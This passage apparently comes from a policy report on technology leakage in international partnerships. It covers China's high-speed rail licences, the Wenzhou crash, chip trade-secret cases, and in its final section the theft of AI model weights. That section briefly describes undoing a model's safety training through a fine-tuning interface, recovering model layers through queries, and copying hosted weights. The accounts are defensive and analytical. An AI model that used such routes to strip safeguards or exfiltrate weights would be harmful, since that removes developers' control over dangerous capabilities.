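In the receiving cities, growth in the transferred technologies was 1.7 times the growth in everything else. In other cities it was 1.3 times. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an extra rise of about a third in the receiving cities. The full calculation, which uses every year and allows each city and field its own trend, gives an extra rise of 42%. The effect was larger for "utility models", a Chinese type of patent for modest improvements in shape or structure (38%), than for full inventions (27%). As a check, Lin and colleagues picked 13 patent classes at random and treated them as if they had been transferred. They repeated this 100 times and found a significant positive effect only three times.

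Some of the growth in patents came from firms that had received nothing under the contracts. When Lin and colleagues excluded all patents by CSR and CNR firms, the effect fell to about 21%, and when they also excluded the ministry's 1,172 certified suppliers, it was still 20%. But this spillover occurred almost entirely in cities where universities had already patented in related fields before the transfer. Elsewhere, only the train makers patented more. This strongly supports the idea of absorptive capacity, because similar factories received technology in both kinds of city.

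*Does foreign technology transfer spur domestic innovation?* (Lin, Qin and Xie, 2021), the published version of the study, adds that nearby firms also became more productive and increased their revenue. Firms working on similar technology gained more than firms that sold to or bought from the recipients. In the car industry, by contrast, some of the learning seems to have spread through shared suppliers. A plausible reason for the difference is that the railway ministry deliberately brought universities into the work, and a university laboratory that has studied a Japanese motor can use what it learned in projects for quite different firms.

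The 42% probably overstates the effect of the foreign technology alone. The transfers began just as Liu launched an enormous building programme, which would have encouraged train makers to invent even without Kawasaki's blueprints. Leaving out the certified suppliers removes this problem from the spillover estimate but not from the estimate for the recipients. The research money that followed the 2008 agreement is also a problem, because it went to universities and laboratories in the same fields, and probably in many of the same cities. A patent count also gives trivial and major improvements the same weight. Still, the sharp rise began soon after the transfers and was concentrated in the transferred technologies, so the foreign contracts probably contributed something.

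These figures cover only patents filed in China. In a summary published by LSE, Lin and colleagues left open whether Chinese competition discourages train makers elsewhere from inventing. *Heading Off Track* (2021), by ITIF, a Washington think tank highly critical of Chinese trade policy, argues that it does. According to ITIF, CRRC, formed by the 2015 merger of CSR and CNR, holds about 95% of the Chinese market. ITIF wants other countries to block Chinese takeovers of rail firms and keep Chinese makers out of public contracts, partly because it believes these makers benefit from stolen intellectual property.

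### Kawasaki's complaint

Kawasaki came closest to taking such an accusation to court. In the summer of 2011, as the Beijing-Shanghai line opened, news emerged that China was applying abroad for patents on high-speed trains. A ministry official said there were 21 international applications, covering train assembly, bodies and bogies (the frames that carry the wheels), in the United States, Brazil, Europe, Russia and Japan, according to CNIPA's *Rail Patents 'Do Not Violate IPR'*, a page from China's patent office. Kawasaki's chairman, Tadaharu Ohashi, said the company would take legal action if the applications broke its agreements with China, according to China Economic Review's *China denies Japanese rail patent infringement claims*.

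Kawasaki's case rested on a field-of-use clause in the licence. Harada Takuma, a Kawasaki manager who had worked on the project, said the clause allowed China to use the expertise and blueprints only for trains within China, according to Fortune's *Did China steal Japan's high-speed train?* (2013). He said Kawasaki had known the deal was risky and had relied on the contract's terms.

Chinese officials and CSR replied that the newer trains were their own work. Kawasaki had supplied a 200 km/h train in 2004, and CSR said it had independently developed the technology for 300 to 350 km/h. The Japan Times' *China claims its rail tech superior to Japan's* (2011) reported that a ministry spokesman, Wang Yongping, called China's technology far superior to Japan's. When Kawasaki repeated its complaint, a vice-minister of science dismissed it as "nonsense" and urged Chinese companies to file more patents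 overseas, according to China Daily's *IPR fears won't derail bullet train exports* (2013).

In 2010, before the quarrel over patents, the ministry had described the new trains more modestly. It said that Chinese industry had produced them by "learning and systematically compiling and re-innovating" foreign technology, according to Planetizen's *Chinese HSR Producers Accused of Copying Technology* (2010). In 2009, the ministry had ordered 140 trains for 350 km/h from Sifang, which became the CRH380A. Railway News' *China Buys Kawasaki Heavy Ind. Bullet Trains* (2009) described them as using Kawasaki's technology under licence.

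Both sides could be largely right. Sifang's engineers did new work, since a train that runs at 350 km/h needs a different nose, a stiffer body and more power than one built for 200. But a clause that limits where a licensee may use know-how still applies to an improved train if that train depends on the original know-how. To settle the matter, a court would have needed the contracts, which neither side published, and the design files of both trains, but Kawasaki never sued.

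Kawasaki agreed to the transfer of its technology for use inside China and received its fee. Use abroad would count as a leak if Harada described the licence correctly. According to Lin and colleagues, Chinese law stopped the recipients from patenting the technology they received but let them patent whatever they developed from it. When Chinese high-speed trains first ran on a foreign line, between Jakarta and Bandung in 2023, they were derived from the Fuxing and were two generations removed from Kawasaki's blueprints. The limit on use abroad lost its value because the licensee kept redesigning the trains. A similar clause covering an AI training method would probably lose its value much faster, since the partners' engineers may rewrite the code every week.

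### The collision at Wenzhou

On 23 July 2011 a high-speed train ran into the back of another on a viaduct near Wenzhou, in eastern China, killing 40 people and injuring 172. Because the trains and their control systems drew on foreign technology, many commentators blamed the accident on China absorbing that technology too quickly.

On this line, trackside equipment detects where each train is using electric currents in the rails, and a control centre at each station uses this to set the signals. During a violent thunderstorm, a fuse blew in the control centre at Wenzhou South, and a signal showed green for a stretch of track where the system could no longer detect trains. Engineers normally design signals to turn red when anything breaks, but this one did not. A technician noticed three faulty signals but missed the fourth, according to Railway Gazette's summary of the official report.

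The dispatcher, Zhang Hua, was handling at least ten trains. He told the driver of train D3115 to proceed with caution and, if he met a red light, to drive by sight below 20 km/h. The faulty signalling then stopped the train. The driver tried for more than seven minutes to override the automatic protection and could not reach Zhang by radio. Zhang's display showed the line as clear, so he let the next train, D301, set off. D3115 then got moving again, reached a section where the detection worked, and reappeared on the display. Less than a minute later, D301 hit it at 99 km/h.

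The State Council, China's cabinet, published the investigators' report on 28 December 2011, more than a month after the legal deadline. The investigators traced the fault to the design of the control centre, a type called LKD2-T1. An institute in Beijing had developed it without a formal development team or comprehensive testing, Han reported in the *International Railway Journal*. The institute's parent, the state-owned China Railway Signal and Communication Corporation (CRSC), had not supervised the work properly. The ministry then let Wenzhou South install the equipment before anyone had tested it enough. It had been in use there since September 2009 (Beijing Review, 2011), so nearly two years of normal service had not exposed the flaw.

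Poor management made the fault deadly. Li, Tang and colleagues reconstructed the decisions in *A Hybrid Human and Organisational Analysis Method for Railway Accidents*, using the official report, ministry documents and interviews with Chinese railway experts. Zhang was on a twelve-hour shift, and in the minutes before he released D301 he also dealt with eight other trains. Emergency rules made D3115's driver answerable to both the dispatcher and the station operator, and neither was sure who should act. Zhang also believed that the system was fail-safe, so he took a clear display to mean that the track was clear. The ministry had rushed its technical reviews to keep construction ahead of schedule.

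After the crash, the ministry recalled the flawed equipment and modified the controls on three lines (Xin 2011, *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'*). The cabinet held 54 people responsible. Progressive Railroading reported that those it blamed most were Liu; his engineer Zhang Shuguang, who had declared the foreign technology mastered in 2007; and CRSC's chairman, Ma Cheng. They were convenient to blame, since Liu and Zhang had already lost their posts in a corruption case and Ma had collapsed and died while investigators were questioning him. This is a reason to doubt how the government divided the blame, but the technical findings are probably sound because they embarrassed a state-owned company and a ministry.

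### Whether a sealed component played a part

Nearly three months before the report came out, the *Wall Street Journal* suggested another cause. Areddy and Shirouzu's *China Bullet Trains Trip on Technology* draws on interviews with more than a dozen rail executives about the automatic train protection, the onboard equipment that stops a train when it receives a danger signal. The Beijing company Hollysys supplied it, using important components from Hitachi. Hitachi feared that Chinese engineers would copy these components, so it delivered them as "black boxes", without the blueprints. Hitachi executives conceded that this makes equipment harder to understand during testing, and one called it "generally a mystery" how Hollysys could build the parts into a larger safety system without knowing how they worked.

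If this had caused the crash, it would be a serious argument against secrecy between partners. An engineer who can't see inside a component can test it in the situations she thinks of, but she can't work out how it will fail in others. A partner in an AI project who receives a finished model without its test records would have the same difficulty.

The link to Wenzhou is very weak, however. The equipment that failed was the control centre on the ground, which, according to Li and colleagues, CRSC's institute designed and another CRSC company manufactured. Hollysys's equipment was on the trains. It stopped D3115 when the signals went wrong, and it let D301 continue because the ground system reported a clear track. Even with all of Hitachi's blueprints, Hollysys's engineers would have built a device that obeyed that false report. The on-board equipment may have played a part, because D3115's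 driver needed more than seven minutes to get the train moving again, but Li and colleagues attribute the delay to faulty codes from the track.

Areddy and Shirouzu wrote that nobody could yet know what role the signalling parts had played. They reported that a Hitachi spokesman believed Hollysys fully understood the components after Hitachi had explained them. Hollysys said that its equipment had worked normally. Retellings such as the one by IEEE Spectrum were less cautious. It described the Hollysys story as looking "darker" and raised concerns about the company's controls in Chinese nuclear power stations.

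The best evidence that Hollysys had trouble with its own system comes from another installation. A European engineer told the *Journal* that a computer in the driver's cab kept freezing and showing old information. The operators started passenger service rather than cancel an opening ceremony, and had someone sit in the cab to check that the seconds on the computer's clock were still moving. This was reckless, but the engineer did not say the fault lay in a Hitachi part, and the company later fixed it.

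The ground equipment may also have contained some foreign hardware. The Zhengzhou Evening News (2011) quoted an insider who said that most of China's fastest lines combined imported hardware with Chinese software, and that the control system used at Wenzhou relied mainly on the Chinese part. The insider blamed the software. Even if the control centre did contain a sealed foreign circuit, the investigators' main complaint was that nobody had properly tested the whole assembly, and testers can cut the power to a circuit and check whether the signal turns red without knowing the circuit's design.

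A better-supported explanation is that the ministry wanted to use Chinese suppliers before they had time to learn the technology. Its rules effectively kept foreign firms from bidding for signalling contracts on their own, so companies new to high-speed rail had to assemble the most safety-critical systems while the network was growing at record speed. In an analysis published soon after the crash, the Carnegie Endowment (2011) argued that China's ambition to absorb foreign technology and deploy it on a vast scale had exceeded its ability to operate it safely. China was very capable of absorbing the technology for building trains, but this did not give it the habits needed to test and operate them.

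Dong (2012) came to a similar view in a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She found that nobody in the ministry's organisation had analysed the hazards systematically and that the safety requirements were vague and poorly enforced. She mainly recommended creating a separate train safety authority at the highest level. The ministry had bargained well with Kawasaki and Siemens because it was the only buyer, but it was also the only body that could refuse to approve its own equipment. In 2013 the government abolished the ministry and split its work between a company that runs the railways and an agency that regulates them.

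## How secrets left chip partnerships

Kawasaki never sued, so outsiders can only guess whether China broke the terms of its licence. Chip companies sue more readily, and prosecutors in several countries have brought criminal cases over stolen chip technology. The indictments, pleas and judgments record which engineer copied which file and who received it, which defect surveys and patent counts can't show.

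### Why chip makers guard their recipes and still share them

A chip factory builds chips in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film, print a pattern on it with light and etch away the parts that the pattern leaves exposed. In some steps, called implants, machines fire atoms of another element into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Most of the machines come from a few suppliers that sell to every manufacturer they lawfully can. A rival can therefore buy much the same equipment, but it doesn't come with the recipe, which is the working sequence of hundreds of steps and the temperatures, gases, doses and timings for them.

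Small faults add up over the many steps of making a chip. If a process has 600 steps and each leaves 99.9% of the chips unharmed, about 55% survive them all (0.999^600). At 99.99% per step, about 94% survive. Engineers find the better settings by running wafers, measuring the results and trying again, often for years. A company that gets hold of someone else's settings can skip many of those trials.

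The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. United Microelectronics Corporation, et al* (2018), an indictment over files taken from the American memory maker Micron, describes the documents that contain such a recipe. One 233-page document, a "process traveler", covered every factory step in making a memory chip. A spreadsheet gave the implant settings for every type of transistor, and another file specified how far apart the parts of the chip must be to avoid interfering with each other. Another 260 pages explained why Micron had changed its process from one generation to the next. Anyone holding these files had both the process and the reasons behind it, whereas China's train builders had received foreign blueprints without the reasons.

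Chip makers develop processes together because each new generation costs more than the last and the physics is the same for everyone. IBM led a group nicknamed its "fab club", which included AMD, GlobalFoundries, STMicroelectronics and Samsung, according to *GlobalFoundries Sues IBM Over Sharing Leading-Edge Chip IP with Intel, Rapidus* (Shilov, 2023). Members shared the cost of finding a process that worked, then competed for customers. Despite this sharing, GlobalFoundries gave up on advanced chips in 2018 because of the cost of development, as Nellis (2021) reported.

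### Memory chips for Fujian Jinhua

DRAM is the working memory of computers and phones. In early 2016 China had no advanced DRAM maker, so that February the state set up Fujian Jinhua, with $5.65 billion, to become one.

Jinhua's partner was United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Under their cooperation agreement, UMC would develop two generations of DRAM process and Jinhua would mass-produce the chips. Jinhua was to pay $300 million for equipment and another $400 million as the work advanced, and the two companies would jointly own the results. Taiwan's economics ministry approved the deal. But UMC did not make DRAM, so it would first have to acquire the know-how it had promised to transfer.

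UMC acquired Micron's trade secrets partly by hiring Micron's staff. In September 2015 it recruited Stephen Chen, a former president of Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary, as a senior vice-president. He led the negotiations with Jinhua and hired two more Micron engineers, J.T. Ho and Kenny Wang, who brought Micron's confidential files with them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case* sets out the facts that UMC later admitted. UMC's own IT department found Micron's material on Ho's computer. Chen then approved two laptops that were not connected to the company network, so that staff could keep using the material without the IT department noticing. Wang used one of the files to adjust UMC's design rules for the new chip.

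When Taiwanese investigators searched UMC's offices, Ho and Wang asked a colleague to hide papers, USB drives and a laptop. The investigators recovered only one of the two off-network laptops, and someone had reformatted the other's hard drive. That same month, Chen became president of Jinhua, in charge of its factory.

In the indictment, prosecutors alleged that Wang had downloaded more than 900 files in his last weeks at Micron, including documents on its most advanced DRAM. He had told Micron he was leaving to join a family business and had signed a declaration that he was keeping nothing. Prosecutors valued the secrets at between $400 million and $8.75 billion.

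UMC describes a much smaller offence. It pleaded guilty over a single secret, which concerned technology that had been in mass production for years. According to the company, an engineer entered some numbers from that secret into an early draft of the design rules in August 2016, without top management's knowledge. UMC says it then cleaned up the process and sent it to Jinhua in September 2018 with none of Micron's secrets in it. UMC has good reason to play down the offence, but it also reports that a Taiwanese court, after a four-month trial, found no evidence that the secret had reached Jinhua and refused prosecutors' request to take $700 million from UMC. Air Freight News, reporting the same verdict, said the engineers had shared Micron's secrets with a Chinese company. UMC's version fits better with the court's refusal to take the money.

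That court sentenced three engineers to between four and a half and six and a half years in prison and fined UMC NT$100 million, about $3.4 million. In January 2022 an appeal court cleared one of them and cut Ho's term to a year and Wang's to six months, according to TIPLO's *UMC handed TWD20 million for trade secrets theft lawsuit launched by Micron* (2022). It also reduced UMC's fine to NT$20 million. In the United States, UMC paid a $60 million fine in 2020. It settled with Micron the next year for an undisclosed sum (UMC, 2021).

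Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted Jinhua in February 2024 after a trial without a jury in San Francisco. Her one-page order does not discuss her reasons, according to the Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024). By then the company had already suffered most of its punishment. The US Commerce Department had put it on the Entity List, a register of organisations that need a licence to obtain American technology, in 2018. Jinhua's $6 billion factory was within months of full production, and the listing cut off its supply of chipmaking equipment and drove away its foreign engineers, according to Air Freight News' *Chinese chipmaker cleared in US criminal trade secrets case*, which carries a Bloomberg report. The listing, an administrative decision that required no trial, set Jinhua back more than five years before the acquittal.

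The evidence supports a leak from Micron to UMC but does not establish one from UMC to Jinhua. But Chen had run a Micron factory, and he certainly took what he knew with him to Jinhua.

### AMD's licence and the Hygon processor

In 2016 AMD agreed to license processor designs to a Chinese joint venture, THATIC, for $293 million plus royalties. The venture's owners included public and private Chinese companies and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The designs used x86, the instruction set that most PCs and servers run on. Very few companies have the right to use it.

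THATIC worked through two other companies, HMC and Hygon, according to Tom's Hardware's *China Finds Zen*. HMC handled the technology, and AMD owned 51% of HMC, according to a trade blog's defence of the deal on MacSurfer. Together the two companies produced Hygon's Dhyana processors, based on AMD's first Zen design. There is no public evidence that the Chinese side took more than the contract allowed, so this was an agreed transfer.

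In June 2019 the Commerce Department put AMD's Chinese partners on the Entity List, and the *Wall Street Journal* published a critical investigation of the deal a week later. Robert Spalding, a retired general who had worked at the National Security Council, told the *Journal* that AMD had given away "the keys to the kingdom". The *Journal* also reported that Pentagon officials had tried to get AMD to submit the venture to the government committee that reviews foreign investment. AMD had refused, arguing that the committee had no authority over joint ventures.

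Tom's Hardware's *AMD Fires Back at China Chip Accusations in Strongly Worded Statement* reproduces AMD's long reply. AMD said it had briefed the Defense and Commerce departments from 2015 onwards and met no objection, and that Commerce had told it the technology was not restricted. It also said the technology performed less well than other processors already on sale. AMD said it had protections in place to stop its partners from using the designs to develop later generations, but it did not describe those protections.

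AMD seems to have the better case on legality. Its argument about performance is weaker, because someone who buys a faster processor gets only the chip, while a partner with the design of a slightly slower one can learn how its makers solved problems that a finished chip doesn't reveal. The protections against reuse are therefore the most important part of AMD's defence, and outsiders can't check them.

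AMD limited what it handed over. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, called the deal a "single-generation technology license", according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Not Conducting Further Technology Transfers of x86 IP to China JV*, and the venture never received the next design, Zen 2. This limit also reduced what AMD lost when the Entity List effectively ended the venture. AMD had received $226 million in licence fees from 2016 to 2018 and $60 million in the first quarter of 2019, so it already had almost all of the $293 million.

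The listing ended AMD's help, but Hygon kept the Zen design. It sold shares in Shanghai in 2022 and still makes x86 processors. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much of its newer chips derives from Zen, and Kawasaki had the same difficulty with the redesigned trains.

### An engineer at the Toshiba and SanDisk plant

Toshiba of Japan and SanDisk of the United States made flash memory, which keeps its data when the power is off, in a shared factory in Yokkaichi, Japan, where engineers from both companies worked. Yoshitaka Sugita, a SanDisk engineer, copied secret files there and took them to the South Korean company that became SK Hynix, where he started work in July 2008.

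Sugita's employer was SanDisk, so Toshiba had not chosen him and could not discipline him, but he could reach Toshiba's files with his badge. When the two companies sued SK Hynix in March 2014, each described the stolen data, in nearly the same words, as its own proprietary technical information, CDRinfo reported. Both may have been right, because much of the factory's know-how was foreground technology.

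Police arrested Sugita on the day the companies announced their lawsuits, nearly six years after he changed jobs. The Tokyo District Court sentenced him to five years in prison and fined him 3 million yen. According to Design World, the presiding judge said Sugita leaked the data to secure his position at his new workplace. Toshiba had demanded 109.15 billion yen, about $1.07 billion, from SK Hynix. In December 2014 it accepted $278 million, roughly a quarter of that (Electronics360, *Toshiba, SK Hynix Settle NAND Flash Theft Dispute*, 2014). SanDisk, which had sued separately in California, settled in 2015.

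The theft did not end any of the relationships. SanDisk was already calling its venture with Toshiba, then nearly 15 years old, one of the most successful partnerships in the industry. SK Hynix had been Toshiba's business partner as well as its competitor, and in 2018 it helped finance the purchase of Toshiba's memory business. A chip company may be suing a rival that is also its supplier, customer or future investor, which gives both sides a reason to settle.

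### IBM, GlobalFoundries and the next partners

For many years IBM developed chip processes with other companies at a research complex in Albany, New York. In a deal agreed in 2014 and completed in 2015, it left manufacturing and handed its factories to GlobalFoundries, one of those companies. IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take the business and gave it about 16,000 patents and patent applications, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In return, GlobalFoundries agreed to supply IBM with processors for ten years.

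The arrangement depended on GlobalFoundries continuing to develop advanced processes. When it stopped in 2018, IBM turned to Samsung and later demanded $2.5 billion in damages from GlobalFoundries. IBM and GlobalFoundries sued each other over the contract in 2021.

In April 2023, GlobalFoundries sued IBM, accusing it of passing trade secrets to two new partners, Intel and Rapidus, a new Japanese chip maker that wanted IBM's most advanced process. According to GlobalFoundries (2023), it and IBM had developed the technology together in Albany over decades, and the 2015 sale had given GlobalFoundries the sole right to license or disclose it. GlobalFoundries pointed out that IBM executives had themselves said the new partnerships built on decades of research in Albany. It also accused IBM of recruiting its engineers from a nearby factory and asked the court to stop the recruiting.

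IBM called the allegations "entirely baseless" and saw the suit as an attempt to gain leverage in the older dispute. Shilov reads the claim more narrowly than GlobalFoundries does, as covering only what IBM's own chip division developed before the sale, not the later joint projects with GlobalFoundries and Samsung. Either way, a court would have had to separate the knowledge IBM had sold from what its researchers had learned since. Those researchers had stayed at IBM after the sale and would still have remembered their ten years of experiments.

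In December 2023, a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss GlobalFoundries' trade secrets lawsuit against IBM, finding it "hard to take seriously" IBM's argument that it could not tell which technologies were at issue (Bloomberg Law, *IBM Must Face GlobalFoundries Chip Tech Trade Secrets Lawsuit*, 2023). The ruling meant only that GlobalFoundries had described its secrets clearly enough to proceed. In a side dispute over documents from Intel, *In re Subpoena to Intel Corporation et al* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California) treated any connection between those secrets and IBM's work with Intel as an open question. Nobody ever answered that question in public, and on 2 January 2025 IBM and GlobalFoundries settled all their lawsuits on confidential terms and said they would explore working together again (IBM, 2025).

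### Two ways SMIC caught up

SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker, learned from foreign companies both with and without their consent. Soon after its founding in 2000, it hired many engineers from TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader. TSMC sued in 2003, accusing SMIC of stealing process secrets, and in 2005 SMIC agreed to pay $175 million. TSMC soon sued again, alleging that SMIC was still using its technology, and a California jury sided with TSMC in 2009. SMIC then agreed to pay another $200 million and to give TSMC shares and warrants worth about a tenth of the company. The two companies had no joint project through which secrets could have passed, but SMIC had hired people who knew how TSMC worked.

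SMIC's later arrangement with the Belgian research institute imec was open and lawful. In June 2015 SMIC, imec, the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and an affiliate of the American chip designer Qualcomm set up a research company in Shanghai to develop a 14-nanometre process (smaller numbers label newer generations of chips). SMIC held the majority, and the Belgian king attended the signing, according to Semiconductor Digest's *SMIC, Huawei, imec, and Qualcomm in joint investment*. Electronics360's *SMIC, Qualcomm, IMEC in 14nm Process Development Deal* (2015) reported that SMIC was then at 28 nanometres, a couple of generations behind the leaders. The market research firm TrendForce (2015) expected SMIC to benefit in three to five years.

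SMIC began volume production at 14 nanometres in 2019. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List that May and added SMIC in December 2020. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, which surprised many people in Washington who had expected the export restrictions to prevent it. The Belgian institute imec and the American company Qualcomm had helped to train the SMIC team that got round those restrictions.

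The venture's contribution to SMIC's 14-nanometre process is uncertain. In 2017 SMIC appointed Liang Mong-song, a former senior engineer at TSMC and Samsung, as joint chief executive, and many observers give him much of the credit. The imec project probably helped, since it gave SMIC's engineers experience with a newer process generation. The venture was a reasonable commercial decision in 2015, and its strategic drawbacks became clear only later. It is a much weaker example of lost secrets than TSMC's case.

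### The routes by which technology left

Every proven theft in these cases involved engineers who changed employers. Chen, Ho and Wang came from Micron, Sugita left SanDisk, and SMIC recruited from TSMC. Such theft can also happen without a partnership. In 2026 a South Korean court sentenced a former Samsung employee to seven years in prison for giving CXMT, a Chinese DRAM maker, more than 600 steps of a manufacturing process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung engineer sentenced to 7 years in prison*. He supplied the data for $2 million, half a percent of what Jinhua had promised UMC for developing DRAM technology.

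CXMT's rise also shows how little Jinhua's setback delayed China. CXMT ranked fourth in the world DRAM market in the second quarter of 2026, with a 10% share, according to the state-owned China Daily (Zhang 2026, *Chinese memory chipmaker narrows gap to global top three*). *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing 2026) names CXMT and the flash maker YMTC as the main sources of Chinese memory. Stolen data probably saved CXMT some time, but the company also had state support and technical documents bought from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker.

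A partnership adds a reason to hire engineers and a place to copy secrets to. UMC needed DRAM engineers because it had promised DRAM to Jinhua, and the company that lost its secrets was not a party to the contract. UMC's IT staff detected the stolen files, but the manager who had to deliver the project got around them by issuing two laptops. A joint AI laboratory that recruits researchers from American companies, as it would under the bridge-power proposal, would be in a similar position to UMC and could end up holding stolen material that none of its members had asked for.

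A partner can also pass technology on to its next partner, as GlobalFoundries alleged IBM did. This can happen without theft, because companies that are good at research attract new collaborators and bring to each project what their people learned in the last one. IBM's earlier partners had no say in its choice of Rapidus as a partner. The case also shows that rights to jointly developed technology can be disputed after one partner sells its business. IBM's researchers kept the knowledge, while GlobalFoundries believed it had bought the rights.

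In the AMD and imec cases, the partners did what they had agreed to do, but circumstances changed. AMD's licence was permitted at first and prohibited three years later, and imec's project acquired a blacklisted shareholder after four years. Three years after IBM chose GlobalFoundries to manufacture advanced chips, the company had stopped developing them. All three agreements rested on political or strategic assumptions that stopped being true while the technology was still useful.

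Lawsuits have not been a good way to contain a leak, because they take so long:

| Dispute | When technology moved | First verdict or settlement | Value claimed | Known payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micron, UMC and Jinhua | 2015–2016 | 2020 | $400 million to $8.75 billion (US prosecutors) | $60 million US fine, smaller fine in Taiwan; settlements undisclosed |
| Toshiba and SK Hynix | 2008 | 2014 | About $1.07 billion | $278 million |
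| GlobalFoundries and IBM | After 2015 (alleged) | 2025 | Unspecified damages | Undisclosed |

A delay of four to six years may be tolerable when the loss is money, since a court can order the recipient to pay, but it is far too long for a dangerous AI capability, which the recipient could use within days. The threat of prison may still deter people like Sugita, who wanted a secure job and could expect to be a suspect.

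### What lawsuits leave out

These cases all became public because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often chip partnerships leak. Four leaks would be much more worrying among forty partnerships than among four thousand. Bai and colleagues could estimate typical spillover in cars because they looked at every important joint venture, including those that taught the Chinese partner nothing. Research on how firms design alliances also uses large samples of contracts. Court records offer no such sample because they leave out partnerships that kept their secrets. Even the Toshiba and SanDisk venture, which appears here as a failure, produced memory chips for many years before and after Sugita copied his files.

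Some leaks also never lead to a lawsuit, because a company may not notice the theft or may prefer to settle quietly rather than tell its customers. Toshiba's data had been in South Korea for years before anyone was arrested, and a more careful thief might have escaped. The number of lawsuits therefore understates the number of leaks, but it also makes partnerships look worse than they are, and nobody knows how far the two errors cancel out.

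The choice of defendants also reflects politics. The US Justice Department brought the Jinhua case as part of its China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage that it ended in 2022 after critics said it encouraged discrimination against Asian Americans. Accusations from such a campaign need particular care. In July 2026 the department dropped its first economic espionage case against a Chinese state-owned company, Pangang, one week into the trial and after 15 years of litigation, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. It gave no reason. Secrets may still have been taken in either case, since prosecutors have to meet a very high standard of proof, but a count of thefts based on indictments would have included both Pangang and Jinhua, which was acquitted.

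Court cases also over-represent leaks that leave evidence. Wang's downloads appeared in Micron's records, and investigators could look for Ho's USB drives. The knowledge Chen gained from years of running a DRAM factory left no such evidence when he moved to UMC and then to Jinhua, and he broke no law by remembering it. Lawyers therefore concentrate on files, though the car data suggest that much of what partners learn is not passed on in files.

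## Access to model weights

Even with Micron's files, UMC needed a factory and a team of engineers to make a memory chip, whereas someone who copies an AI model's weights immediately has a working product.

### What a copied file is worth

A copy of the weights performs as well as the original. Copying also leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice a theft.

Suppose a model has a trillion weights and its developer stores each in one byte, a common way to save memory:

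size = 10¹² weights × 1 byte = 1 terabyte = 8 × 10¹² bits

time on a 10-gigabit link = 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). At one byte per parameter, its weights would take 37 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, which is ordinary equipment in a data centre. By comparison, Sifang took six years to get from Kawasaki's contract to a train of its own design.

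A thief still needs computers that can hold the model. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, just enough for the trillion-weight example. It costs a few hundred thousand dollars, and cloud companies rent such servers by the hour. Serving millions of users would take thousands of them, but a group that wants help with one cyberattack needs only a few. The thief also needs software to run the model. Free programs can run most published designs, but for a secret design the thief would have to write or steal the missing code.

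The weights do not include the training data, the training code or the records of failed experiments, so a thief cannot use them to repeat the training run or plan a better one. They do help somewhat with the next model, because the thief can train the stolen model further or have it write unlimited training data. The stolen model can also do research. According to Anthropic (2026), Alibaba used the American company's model, Claude, to help build its training systems and study new model designs. As models do more AI research, it will become easier for whoever has a model to build its successor.

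A stolen model also loses value as others catch up. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Anthropic's Fable until early 2027, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 arrived in July 2026, about five weeks after Fable 5. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights, so anyone who had stolen Fable 5's weights in June would soon have had little advantage in ordinary uses.

### What could leave at each level of access

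A partner who only uses a model through an interface can save its answers for distillation, but the weights stay with the developer, with a small exception. *DistillGuard* (2026) notes that researchers showed in 2024 that carefully chosen queries could recover the projection layer of some commercial models. This layer, which turns a model's internal state into scores for the next token, is a tiny part of the model and is no use alone.

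Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the interface. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a private copy on them. The developer keeps the weights, but the customer may get past the model's refusals. In 2023, researchers from Princeton and other institutions used OpenAI's fine-tuning interface to undo GPT-3.5's safety training with only ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Whether a customer succeeds depends on how carefully the developer screens the examples and tests the resulting model. For a partner who wants a dangerous capability, fine-tuning access can be nearly as good as owning the model, at least until the developer closes the account.

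If the partner hosts the model, the weights are on the partner's machines. The developer can encrypt the files on disk, but an ordinary chip must decrypt the weights to use them, and an administrator who controls the machine can then read them from memory. The partner can also record requests to the model and its answers.

In joint training, the partner's engineers work with the weights as they change, along with the training code, data and test results. They also handle early versions that have not had safety training, which may be more dangerous than the released model.

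A partner with a full copy of the weights can do anything with them, including passing them on, and the developer cannot take them back when the contract ends. The US government could stop AMD from helping its Chinese venture, but Hygon kept the processor design it already had. A government that held a model's weights could likewise keep them after cooperation ended, and it could go on using the model without building anything.

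### Why partners who train together usually hold the weights

A large training run uses tens of thousands of chips, and some of them fail every day. The training program therefore saves a complete copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals and restarts from the latest one after a crash. When the loss rises, engineers load earlier checkpoints to find where the problem began, and testers load them to see what the model can do. A partner whose staff do this work needs access to the stored checkpoints. The partners could restrict that access to a few people, but other staff would then depend on those people whenever something went wrong.

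Training a model across several sites usually gives every site the full weights. In federated training, each partner trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the changes to a coordinator, which averages them and sends back the result. This protects the data, but every partner ends up with the whole model. Methods designed for slow links between sites work similarly. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains a full copy for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes.

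The partners could instead divide the model so that each site holds only some of its layers and cannot run it alone. But the sites would have to exchange intermediate results for every batch of data, which would slow the work badly over long distances. Someone would also have to assemble the whole model to test or deploy it.

Protected hardware helps mainly when a partner hosts the model. Some recent chips can keep a model encrypted everywhere except inside the processor. The developer's server sends the decryption key only after the host's machine has proved which software it is running, a step called attestation. The host can then run the model without being able to read its weights. This helps less in joint training, because the engineers change the software every day, and whoever approves each new version would have to check that it doesn't copy the weights elsewhere.

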